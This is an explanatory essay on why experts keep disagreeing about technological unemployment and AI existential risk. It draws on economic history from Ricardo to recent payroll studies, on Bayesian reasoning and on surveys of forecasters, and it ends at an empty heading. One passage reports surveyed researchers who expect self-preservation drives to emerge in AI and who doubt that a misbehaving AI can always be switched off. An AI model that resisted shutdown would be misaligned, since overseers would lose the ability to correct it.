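# Why Experts Keep Disagreeing When the Evidence Cannot Settle the Question: Technological Unemployment and AI Risk

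## What does it mean for evidence to leave experts divided?

Experts who can all read the same studies sometimes disagree for decades. Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century over whether labor-saving technology can put people out of work permanently. AI researchers and forecasters disagree over whether advanced AI could destroy humanity or take control of its future. New findings have not ended either dispute, though the one about jobs can draw on two centuries of economic history and the one about AI on almost none.

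### The two disputes

Technological unemployment is loss of work caused by labor-saving technology. In the 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes defined it as unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Hardly anyone denies that a machine can put particular people out of work, but experts disagree about whether the loss can be large and lasting, so that demand for human work falls across the whole economy.

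Temporary displacement and a lasting fall in the demand for labor are therefore separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In *What is Technological Unemployment?*, Küsters and Schneider (2025) propose calling the first "impermanent occupational" technological unemployment, in which people from one trade are out of work for a time, then find something else or leave the labor force. They call the second "permanent aggregate" technological unemployment, in which the overall demand for labor falls and no later job creation makes up for it. They distinguish both from a "post-work world", where people work less because technology has made them rich enough to choose to.

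The AI dispute is about the probability that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. Researchers who ask for a number need a more exact definition. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, counted a collapse as unrecoverable if it began before 2100 and kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population below one million for at least a million years. The researchers brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks in 2023. At the end, the worried group's median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%.

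### Bayes's rule, with a cold shower

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio measures what the evidence is worth: it is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule connects them, and it is simplest in odds, where a probability of 80% becomes 4 to 1 and a probability of 20% becomes 1 to 4:

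*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

Suppose two flatmates, Ana and Ben, wonder whether their boiler is failing. Ana knows it is old and puts the chance at 50%. Ben watched an engineer service it last week and puts it at 2%. One morning the shower runs cold. They agree that this happens on 80% of mornings with a failing boiler, and on 20% of mornings with a sound one, because the people upstairs sometimes use up the hot water. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so each of them multiplies their odds by 4. Ana's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%, and Ben's go from 1:49 to 4:49, or about 7.5%.

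Neither has made a mistake, yet the shower has widened the gap between them from 48 percentage points to more than 72. Ana's odds are still 49 times Ben's, and no evidence will change that multiple as long as they agree on the likelihood ratio. A run of evidence can still push both of them so close to certainty that the multiple stops mattering. After five cold showers on unrelated mornings, Ben is at 95% and Ana at 99.9%. They could also disagree about the likelihood ratio. If Ben thinks the neighbors empty the tank so often that a cold shower is just as likely with a sound boiler as with a faulty one, the ratio is 1, and he should not change his estimate.

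The same arithmetic applies to the AI numbers. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832. Moving a typical skeptic to the worried group's estimate would therefore take evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 208, slightly less than four cold showers in a row would provide. That amount of evidence doesn't sound impossible to get, but it is hard to find any to which both sides would assign a likelihood ratio well above 1.

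*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recounts a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. He showed that rational people who update by Bayes's rule must reach the same probability if they start from identical priors and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions and rationality. (Common knowledge means that each knows, knows that the other knows, and so on.) So when experts keep disagreeing, at least one of those conditions fails. The paper singles out identical priors as the doubtful one, which leaves the puzzle of why experts' priors differ and stay different.

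### Four reasons a question stays open

Evidence can leave experts divided because the data that would settle the question do not exist yet, or because the existing data fit both views. Experts may also mean different things by the same words, or agree about what will happen but disagree about how good or bad it would be. The reason for the disagreement matters because more research can supply missing data but will not reconcile people who want different things.

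Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure the mix in both debates. They used several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form show with many scientists and technologists among its guests, into conclusions and the premises behind them. The models then paired optimists with pessimists and classified each root disagreement, meaning one that would remain if the others went away. The average pair looked like this:

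| Type of root disagreement | AI and existential risk | AI and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. The method captures the reasons podcast guests gave in public, which may not be the ones that persuaded them. Speakers also left over 40% of their value judgments unspoken, and the models had to infer these from context, so I would not rely on the exact size of the bottom row. But the gap between the top two rows and the rest is large enough to take seriously.

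Missing data is the plainest obstacle in the AI debate. An existential catastrophe has never happened, and if one does, there may be nobody left to learn from it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argues that ignorance matters more here than randomness, and illustrates the difference with a die. One side certainly has a star on it, and three others might. You could answer 1/6 if asked how confident to be that a star will come up, counting only the star you know about, and 4/6 if asked how plausible it is that one will, counting the possible stars too. Two experts who examined the same die and agree about every side of it might therefore report 17% and 67%.

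The debate about jobs has the same problem whenever it concerns the future. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The experts disagreed far more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the finding that disagreement about AI capabilities accounts for only 5.2% of the variance. Nobody can yet check who is right about the economic effects, because no economy has run on such systems for decades.

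Evidence that fits both views is more frustrating because it seems like it should help. Optimists about jobs point out that new work has historically replaced the work machines took over. Many pessimists accept this history but reply that AI can automate cognition itself, so the old pattern may not repeat. Both accounts predict the historical record, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, no matter how many centuries it covers. Recent data can be just as ambiguous. Karger and colleagues cite an American study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and a Danish study that found a similar fall but no link to whether firms had adopted the technology.

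The evidence on AI risk leaves experts divided in a similar way. In one of the pairs that Koçak and colleagues examine, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, answers that an existential disaster allows no second attempt. We would expect to see a long run of recoverable failures whichever of them is right about unrecoverable ones, so that record doesn't settle their disagreement.

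Confusion over words can affect both debates, and in the jobs debate it is well documented. Küsters and Schneider collected 133 relevant articles that use the term "technological unemployment" from twelve leading economics journals. Of these, 85 do not define it. Ninety-seven state or imply that it can happen and only four say it cannot, but this apparent consensus may cover different claims, because 95 of the 133 articles do not indicate whether they mean temporary or permanent unemployment. If weavers lose their jobs to a new loom and find others two years later, one economist can report a case of technological unemployment and another can report that there was none, from the same data.

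Even the word "unemployment" can mislead here, because the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In the rapid scenario, economists' median forecast has labor force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) falling from 62% to 55% by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the forecast unemployment rate as 6%, lower than in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. The participation rate alone doesn't show whether those 10 million people would be out of work because of a lasting fall in demand for labor or because they no longer needed jobs.

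In the table above, definitions account for almost none of the disagreement about jobs, which seems hard to reconcile with this. Part of the explanation may be that Koçak and colleagues looked for root disagreements only in pairs whose conclusions contradicted each other. That was true of 82% of optimist–pessimist pairs on existential risk but only 37% on jobs. Someone who says AI will make society richer may sound opposed to someone who says it will hurt displaced workers, even though both can be right.

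In the AI debate, the difficulty is usually deciding which outcomes to count. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports a 2022 tournament in which participants forecast risks from all causes by 2100. The median expert put the chance of human extinction at 6%, against 1% for superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. For "catastrophe", a broader category, the figures were 20% and 9%, which narrows the gap from sixfold to about twofold. Some definitions also leave out outcomes that people fear. Rosenberg and colleagues' tests concern population and economic output, so a future in which AI permanently ran the world and kept eight billion people comfortable would not count, although some would call it the loss of everything that matters.

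Values divide experts on AI risk less than one might guess. LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, and one of Rosenberg and colleagues' skeptics wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Values matter more in the jobs debate when it turns from prediction to policy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree partly about causal questions, such as whether the gains will be widely shared, and partly about whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent help to the people it harms. Employment statistics cannot settle that last question, and its answer has no bearing on whether the demand for labor will fall.

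### Camps and spreads

Experts who disagree can be scattered along a scale, each giving a somewhat different number for somewhat different reasons. They can also form camps, which are groups of experts who hold similar views for largely the same reasons. If you know how a member of a camp answers one question, you can guess their answers to several others.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found beliefs linked in this way among 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. Others expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, average agreement that we can always switch off a misbehaving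 AI was 2.93 among academics and 1.29 among AI safety researchers. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. Field also counted beliefs as linked at correlations as low as 0.25, so many people could hold one belief without the other. The survey is therefore decent evidence that these opinions tend to occur together, but weaker evidence that experts form two distinct groups with few people in between.

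The organizers of Rosenberg and colleagues' study recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so its estimates of 20% and 0.12% cannot show that few experts hold views in between either. The study does show that the two groups had different starting points. The skeptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has tended to happen to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

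The difference between a spread of opinion and separate camps affects how expert opinion can be used. In a spread, individual errors partly cancel, and somebody holds the view in the middle. When one camp says 20% and the other says 0.12%, the average is about 10%, which describes neither group well. Members of a camp also share their reasons, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached the same answer separately, and one discovery that undermines a shared reason could change all their views at once.

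Forecasts about AI and jobs look more like a spread than distinct camps. Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within groups than between them when they compared economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Median forecasts for labor force participation in 2050 were 58.3% among economists, 58.2% among superforecasters and 60% among the public. But that comparison sorts people by occupation, so it would not reveal a camp with members in all four groups. The same researchers do find schools of thought in their review of published work on AI and economic growth, ranging from economists who take explosive growth seriously to those who expect AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

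## What have economists argued about machines and unemployment since 1821?

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, taught for years that labor-saving machines benefit every class, apart from some inconvenience while workers and capital move to other trades. He changed his mind in 1821, when he added the chapter "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* and wrote that machines are often "very injurious" to workers.

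### Ricardo's change of mind

Ricardo originally thought that machines would not reduce the number of jobs for long. Suppose a machine lets the same workforce make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many. Half of the stocking makers lose their jobs. But the owner of the capital that used to pay them still wants to earn something with it, and will soon use it to pay the same number of people to make something else. Ricardo thought there would always be something else to make because, as Adam Smith had pointed out, people can eat only so much but never run out of other things to want.

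The flaw he found is that the owner may have turned the capital into a machine, so that it is no longer available for wages. His example is a capitalist who produces food and other necessities with £20,000 of capital. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and £13,000 is in necessities that he pays the workers as wages. Over the year the workers produce £15,000 of necessities. The capitalist keeps £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 left to pay the same wages next year.

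One year he has half of the workers build a machine instead. He still pays everybody, so nobody suffers yet. But at the end of the year he owns a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessities. Once he has taken his usual £2,000, there is £5,500 left for wages:

| | Before the machine | While workers build it | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Output of necessities | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
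| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The capitalist is no poorer, and if the machine makes goods cheaper, his £2,000 buys more. But he can now employ only 42% as much labor as before. Ricardo explained that he had wrongly assumed a country's total output always rises when the part going to landlords and capitalists rises. Owners consider their own part when deciding whether to buy a machine, but the number of workers a country can support depends on the total.

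Ricardo's example works only if total output falls and the owner pays for the machine with money that would have gone to wages. He doubted that these conditions were usual. He expected machines to arrive gradually and to be paid for out of new savings rather than existing wages, and he thought cheaper goods would help owners save more and eventually hire more workers. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

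Readers could therefore find support in the chapter for whichever view they already held. Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, notes that Ricardo's contemporaries Thomas Malthus and J. R. McCulloch read it as a defense of workers' opposition to machines. John Stuart Mill, and later John Hicks, read it as an answer to that opposition.

### The compensation argument and Marx's objection

Some economists still expected the work to come back. Campa (2018), in *Technological Unemployment*, summarizes their explanation, which Karl Marx named the theory of compensation. According to the theory, workers are needed to build the new machines. Lower costs also lead to lower prices, so people buy more of the product or have money left over for something else. Employers spend or invest what they save on wages, which creates jobs elsewhere.

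Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, denied that dismissing workers frees the capital that used to employ them. He imagined a carpet manufacturer who pays 100 workers £30 a year each, then dismisses half of them and spends the £1,500 on machinery. The manufacturer can no longer use that money to hire anyone. Building the machinery employs fewer than 50 people, because its price also covers materials and the builder's profit. That work is also temporary, since the manufacturer will not need to replace the machinery until it wears out. The 50 dismissed workers stop buying food and clothes, which threatens jobs in the trades that supplied them.

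Marx accepted that machinery could increase employment in other industries, but he didn't think this compensated the displaced workers. The new jobs came from new investment and often went to other people, while a worker trained for one narrow task was worth little in a different trade. This is a good objection to the claim that displaced workers end up no worse off, but a weaker one to the claim that total employment recovers, because his carpet example leaves out any fall in the price of carpets, and cheaper goods are supposed to provide much of the compensation.

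Mill conceded, according to Campa, that machinery could temporarily harm workers as a class, and he called arguments to the contrary fallacious, but he thought a lasting loss of employment unlikely in any rich country. According to Ishi's *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2018), the two sides disagreed about the market economy as well as the arithmetic, and Ricardo's chapter cast serious doubt on the market's efficiency.

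Both sides can cite evidence from the nineteenth century. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, find no evidence of large-scale technological unemployment during the Industrial Revolution. But factories wiped out the handloom weavers' workshops soon after 1815, and the real incomes of most home workers and independent artisans fell while factory wages rose. The transition took about a generation. The paper cites an estimate that British wages rose by less than 30% between the 1780s and the mid-1850s, which meant many people waited their whole working lives for the promised gains.

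Mokyr and colleagues think the fears failed to come true mainly because the machines could replace only a limited range of human activities and increased demand for other kinds of work, such as repairing machines and supervising factories. Technology also created whole new industries, which economists at the time largely failed to anticipate. A weaver's child could become a telegraph operator, for example. By the late nineteenth century, most economists outside the Marxist tradition had lost interest in the question. At the end of the 1930s, Blake gave a Marxist answer in *An American Looks at Karl Marx*, arguing that the new industries had only delayed the problem. Displaced workers had found other jobs for a long time, he argued, but technological unemployment had now become "a universal problem".

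### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes had already rejected that conclusion. Ricardo and Smith had counted on people's endless wants to keep everyone employed, but in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* Keynes divided wants into two classes. The desire to be better off than other people may have no limit, but he thought a rich society could satisfy the needs people have regardless of how their neighbors live. He predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. People would then choose to work less, perhaps fifteen hours a week, and share the remaining work as widely as possible.

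Keynes's prediction of a short working week looked like a reasonable extrapolation at the time. The average week in US manufacturing had fallen from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and Mokyr and colleagues point out that the same trend would have brought it to about 25 hours by 2015. Hours kept falling, but more slowly. In the rich Western economies, annual hours per worker fell from roughly 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998, or 29 a week averaged over the whole year, including holidays. Living standards have risen about as much as Keynes expected, but people have taken less of their wealth as free time than he predicted.

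People have not shared the work evenly either. Between 1965 and 2003, Americans who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure a week, while college graduates gained less than one. Mokyr and colleagues attribute part of the growing gap in working hours to an outright decline in work among the less skilled. Some of the new leisure may therefore be closer to unemployment than to the freedom Keynes had in mind.

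During the Depression, economists had trouble telling whether weak spending or machines had reduced the need for workers, since either could cause mass unemployment. In 1935 the labor economist Ewan Clague predicted that machines would go on displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them. Four years later Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, wrote that unemployment had little to do with machines and blamed the price system for failing to create new jobs. The Second World War then brought labor shortages, which are hard to reconcile with Clague's forecast. But war is an unusual source of demand, and a pessimist could reasonably ask what would happen in peacetime.

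### The automation scare of the 1960s

The question came up again when American unemployment stayed high in a growing economy. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about changes in weapons, human rights and production. The committee expected the combination of computers and self-regulating machines, which it called "cybernation", to make output almost unlimited while requiring less and less human labor. It argued that jobs would then no longer work as a way of distributing income, so the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

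As evidence, the committee noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the historical average, yet the official unemployment rate had not fallen below 5.5% during the decade. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted jobs but had none, twice the official count, because the statistics left out people who had given up looking. It also calculated that of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had provided only about 200,000 through its own efforts.

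That August, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, whose members included the economist Robert Solow and Walter Reuther, the head of the auto workers' union. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), explained the same unemployment differently. When workers produce more per hour and more people look for work, unemployment rises unless total output grows fast enough to employ them all or people work shorter hours. US output grew by 5.2% a year between 1947 and 1953 but by only 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year in the second period would have stopped unemployment from rising. In its view, machines determined which workers lost their jobs, and total spending determined how many people were out of work and for how long.

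The two explanations implied different results if the government increased spending power. If machines had made millions of workers unnecessary, machines rather than new workers would have met most of the extra demand from a tax cut. Washington began cutting taxes in early 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.4% to about 4% in two years. This evidence favors the commission, and it is unusually good by the standards of the debate. According to a history of the episode in The American Interest, unemployment was down to 3.4% by the end of the decade and hardly anyone was still arguing about automation.

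The commission won a narrower argument than it might seem, because Congress had asked only about the next ten years. Its studies suggested that a major discovery took about 14 years to reach the market and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy, so any technology that could transform work by 1976 should already have been visible in 1966. This method was sensible for forecasting one decade, but it could not be used to forecast 2000 or 2030. The commission also shared some of its opponents' policy views, recommending a minimum income for families and public jobs for people who could find no others.

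Members of the losing side could fairly say "not yet", because the Vietnam War had helped to bring unemployment down and they had always argued that military spending was hiding the problem. The American Interest dates the first obvious damage from automation to the years after the 1973–74 recession, when wage gains began to go mainly to the best-paid and worst-paid workers while those in the middle fell behind. This differed from the committee's prediction of an economy that would no longer need most people's work.

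### Why theory does not settle the sign

Economists have since found a tidier way to add up the effects that Marx and the compensation theorists argued over. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks, each of which goes to people or to machines. Their model is about the demand for labor, which one can measure by the total pay of all workers:

*total pay = output × labor's share of output*

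Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each accounting for 1% of all spending, and people do 60 of them. Labor's share is then 60%. If machines take over six of those tasks, the displacement effect lowers labor's share to 54%.

Automation also makes production cheaper, so the same spending buys more output, including more of the work that people still do. The size of this productivity effect depends on how much less the machines cost than the people they replace. Output rises by only 0.6% if the machines do the six tasks for 10% less, but by 15% if they do them for 90% less.

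The reinstatement effect occurs when new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines replace old tasks that machines did. If six such new tasks appear, labor's share returns to 60%.

| | Labor's share | Output | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| Machines 10% cheaper than people | 54% | 100.6 | 54.3 |
| Machines 90% cheaper than people | 54% | 114.8 | 62.0 |
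| Machines 10% cheaper, plus six new tasks for people | 60% | 100.6 | 60.4 |

Total pay can rise or fall, and the theory allows all of these rows. Surprisingly, mediocre machines may hurt workers more than excellent ones, because a machine that is barely cheaper than a person replaces the worker without making anyone much richer. Total pay can also fall without a rise in unemployment, since everyone might keep a job and earn less if wages drop far enough.

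Economists therefore have to measure whether the net effect is positive or negative, but they cannot observe tasks directly across a whole economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer the changes from industry data and conclude that US employment has grown more slowly over the past three decades because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly. A pessimist can read this as a sign that compensation is starting to fail, while an optimist can reply that the creation of new tasks has slowed but not stopped, and that nothing in economics rules out its speeding up again.

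### How the method changes the answer

Estimates of how many jobs machines could take depend heavily on what the researcher counts as a job. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerization. They had experts judge whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, trained a statistical classifier on those judgments, and used it to estimate the probability of computerization for all 702 occupations in their data.

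Three years later, the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at roughly 9%. They started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities but used a survey of what individual workers do, so their lower estimate came from a change in method rather than new evidence about what computers can do. Two bookkeepers can have quite different jobs: one may work alone entering figures, while the other spends half the week talking to clients. Frey and Osborne's method gives both the same risk. When the calculation allows for such differences within occupations, many jobs fall below the cutoff for high risk.

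The second method seems better to me for estimating how many whole jobs could disappear, but a survey of existing jobs will not show how employers might reorganize the work. For example, one bookkeeper could talk to all the clients while software does the rest. Both numbers are estimates of what computers could do. They are not forecasts of unemployment, which also depends on whether employers find automation worthwhile and what new work people might find.

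Studies of the effects industrial robots have already had also reach different results. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared US local labor markets whose industries had adopted robots to different degrees. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, or roughly three to six jobs per robot, and lowers wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues compared German regions in a similar way and found that robots eliminated manufacturing jobs but services gained about as many, so total employment hardly changed. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries, most of them European, and found higher productivity but no significant fall in total hours worked.

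Some of this difference may be real, because German firms often kept their existing workers and gave them other tasks, which American firms may be less inclined to do. But the choice of comparison also matters. Comparing regions shows how much worse places with many robots did than places with few, but not how much both gained from cheaper goods, so researchers need a model of trade between regions to get a national total. Comparing firms can make the effect of robots on employment look too favorable. Michael Koch and colleagues found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots added jobs while competitors without robots lost them, so a study of the adopters alone would miss those losses and suggest that robots create employment.

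### Is this time different?

Optimists argue that people have feared permanent mass unemployment for two centuries and been wrong each time, so they are probably wrong now. This record deserves some weight. Mokyr and colleagues recall a union leader's prediction, which Jeremy Rifkin quoted with approval in 1995, that within thirty years the world might need as little as 2% of its labor force to produce everything people demand. Those thirty years have passed, and the prediction was far off.

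But the record consists of a few episodes rather than two hundred independent tests, and in all of them machines left people plenty to do. The same inference would have failed for horses. American farms and cities used more and more horses through most of the nineteenth century, even as railways and steam engines spread. Someone judging by that record in 1900 would have expected demand for horses to survive the internal combustion engine too. It collapsed within a few decades because tractors and trucks could do nearly everything horses did, and nobody found enough new work for horses.

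People are more adaptable than horses, and they also buy things, vote and own property. These are good reasons to expect a different outcome, but they don't depend on how many past alarms were false. Mokyr and colleagues' explanation for the nineteenth century doesn't depend on that number either. If compensation worked because machines could not reason, read or make quick decisions, that history is less reassuring once machines can. They wrote in 2015 that it seemed "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different if AI and robotics kept improving, and AI systems now do much of what they listed.

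The optimists' best reply is that earlier pessimists also had a mechanism, and often the same one. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution quoted the US labor secretary as saying that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines would replace white-collar workers too. Both were wrong about how soon the need for human labor would fall, partly because they considered existing tasks and could not foresee new ones. To show that this time is different, a pessimist therefore has to show that AI can do most of today's jobs and also explain why it would do new tasks better or more cheaply than people from the start.

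That explanation is easier to give for a machine that can learn almost any task than it was for a loom. Even with such a machine, people could keep some work if computing power or robots were scarce enough to be worth saving for other uses, although the wages might be too low to live on. People might also pay extra for a human nurse, teacher or musician. They would still have the endless wants that Smith described, but those wants would support employment only if enough of them were for things that people make or do.

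History cannot easily settle the dispute when pessimists answer "not yet", because a prediction without a date cannot be proved wrong. Rifkin's union leader gave a date, and so did Keynes, whose hundred-year forecast ends in 2030. Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate has no firm deadline, so full employment today does not refute it. Optimists can be just as vague when they promise that new jobs will appear "in the long run", which was too late for the handloom weavers.

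## Why has the evidence on AI and jobs not settled the economists' debate?

Payroll records now let economists track employment month by month, which nobody could do for the handloom weavers. American records show fairly clearly that since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, total employment has not fallen, but employment has weakened for people in their early twenties in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about whether AI caused this weakening, and about what will happen once AI can do far more than it does now.

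### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how much of each occupation's work a language model could automate. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

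The headline number has changed partly because the method changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative fall of 13% in August 2025 and 16% that November, using a regression that accounts for other changes at each firm. The 19% comes from the simpler comparison above, which would have given 15% in July 2025. The gap has therefore widened by about four percentage points in eleven months, rather than the six suggested by comparing 19% with 13%.

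Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. AI could explain this, but so could an ordinary hiring slowdown, which always hurts people looking for a first job. Data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, are more informative. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. They suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge that can be learned from a textbook, which is most of what a new accountant has, than knowledge that comes with practice.

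A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), looks at college majors instead of occupations. Initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for new graduates with the most exposed majors, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little change in base pay. Both results can be true if firms pay the juniors they still hire about as much as before and the people they turn away earn less elsewhere.

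### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google proposed interest rates as a rival explanation soon after the first version of the payroll study appeared. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* summarizes a study by Iscenko and Millet, which found that job postings did fall more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. American interest rates were rising at the time, and employers could not yet have been replacing junior staff with ChatGPT.

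Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. Young people's employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth, and 17.8 points lower after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked and was still growing in 2026. Interest rates are therefore a poor explanation for the gap, though they may well explain why employers began advertising fewer jobs in 2022.

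Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. When the researchers allow for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 17.9-point gap shrinks to 9.1 points. When they also allow for interest rates and remote work, it shrinks to 8.0 points, and the margin of error runs from a 19-point gap to a 3-point advantage for the exposed occupations.

Graduates may have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. But AI is especially good at the sort of thing colleges teach, so controlling for education may also remove part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. Exposure to AI and education are so closely linked that the regression can't show which explanation is right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which favors the second explanation.

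The pandemic also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Exposed occupations are often office jobs, which held up better than most in 2020, so some of their later fall might only have been a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the relative position of exposed occupations had already returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the decline since then has taken it below normal. Government data leave more doubt. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes a study by Tucker that found less hiring of young workers in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, although some of those trends may have begun earlier.

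### No untouched comparison group

Ideally, researchers would measure AI's effect on employment by comparing the economy with an identical one without AI. Since no such economy exists, they compare the occupations, workers or firms that AI should affect most with those it should affect less. Each study's result depends on which comparison group it uses, and AI may have affected all of these groups.

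Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no college degree. They used data for June to August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the main US household survey of employment. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group, even when people who wanted a job but had stopped looking were counted as unemployed. This is evidence against a collapse in graduate employment, but it does not contradict the Census paper, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café still counts as employed. The survey is also much smaller than ADP's payroll data, so it could easily miss an effect limited to a few majors.

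The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes a similar comparison and draws a stronger conclusion. Unemployment has risen over the last three years among young people with and without degrees, so the institute thinks AI is unlikely to be the cause. That follows only if AI does not affect people without degrees. If graduates who cannot find office work apply for jobs in shops and warehouses, they compete with people who have no degree, and unemployment can rise in both groups. The shift toward lower-paying sectors in the Census paper is a small sign that this is happening.

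The Danish study mentioned earlier, by Humlum and Vestergaard, compared firms and found no strong link between adopting generative AI and falling early-career employment, according to Karger and colleagues. If AI were replacing junior staff, we would expect the firms that use it to have cut junior jobs most. Of the findings here, this is the hardest to reconcile with the AI explanation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give several reasons why comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can mislead. Firms that adopt AI may already have been growing faster, and measures of adoption are poor. A firm without AI may also stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them soon, or because it is losing customers to a competitor that has AI, much as Spanish factories that adopted robots took work from those that did not. These objections are reasonable, but if a hiring freeze at a firm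 without AI can also count as an effect of AI, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory that AI reduces junior hiring.

The choice of exposure measure also matters. GPT-4's ratings estimate what a language model could do, while the Claude data show what people use one for. Neither predicts whether employers will want fewer workers, because if accountants work twice as fast, their firm might employ fewer of them or take on twice as many clients. Johnston and Makridis compared whole sectors using US data up to 2024 and found that exposure was associated with higher employment. Karger and colleagues asked economists which occupations would grow by 2030 and found no relationship between the answers and a standard exposure rating, which suggests that these economists do not think exposure alone predicts who will lose work.

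### Flat totals

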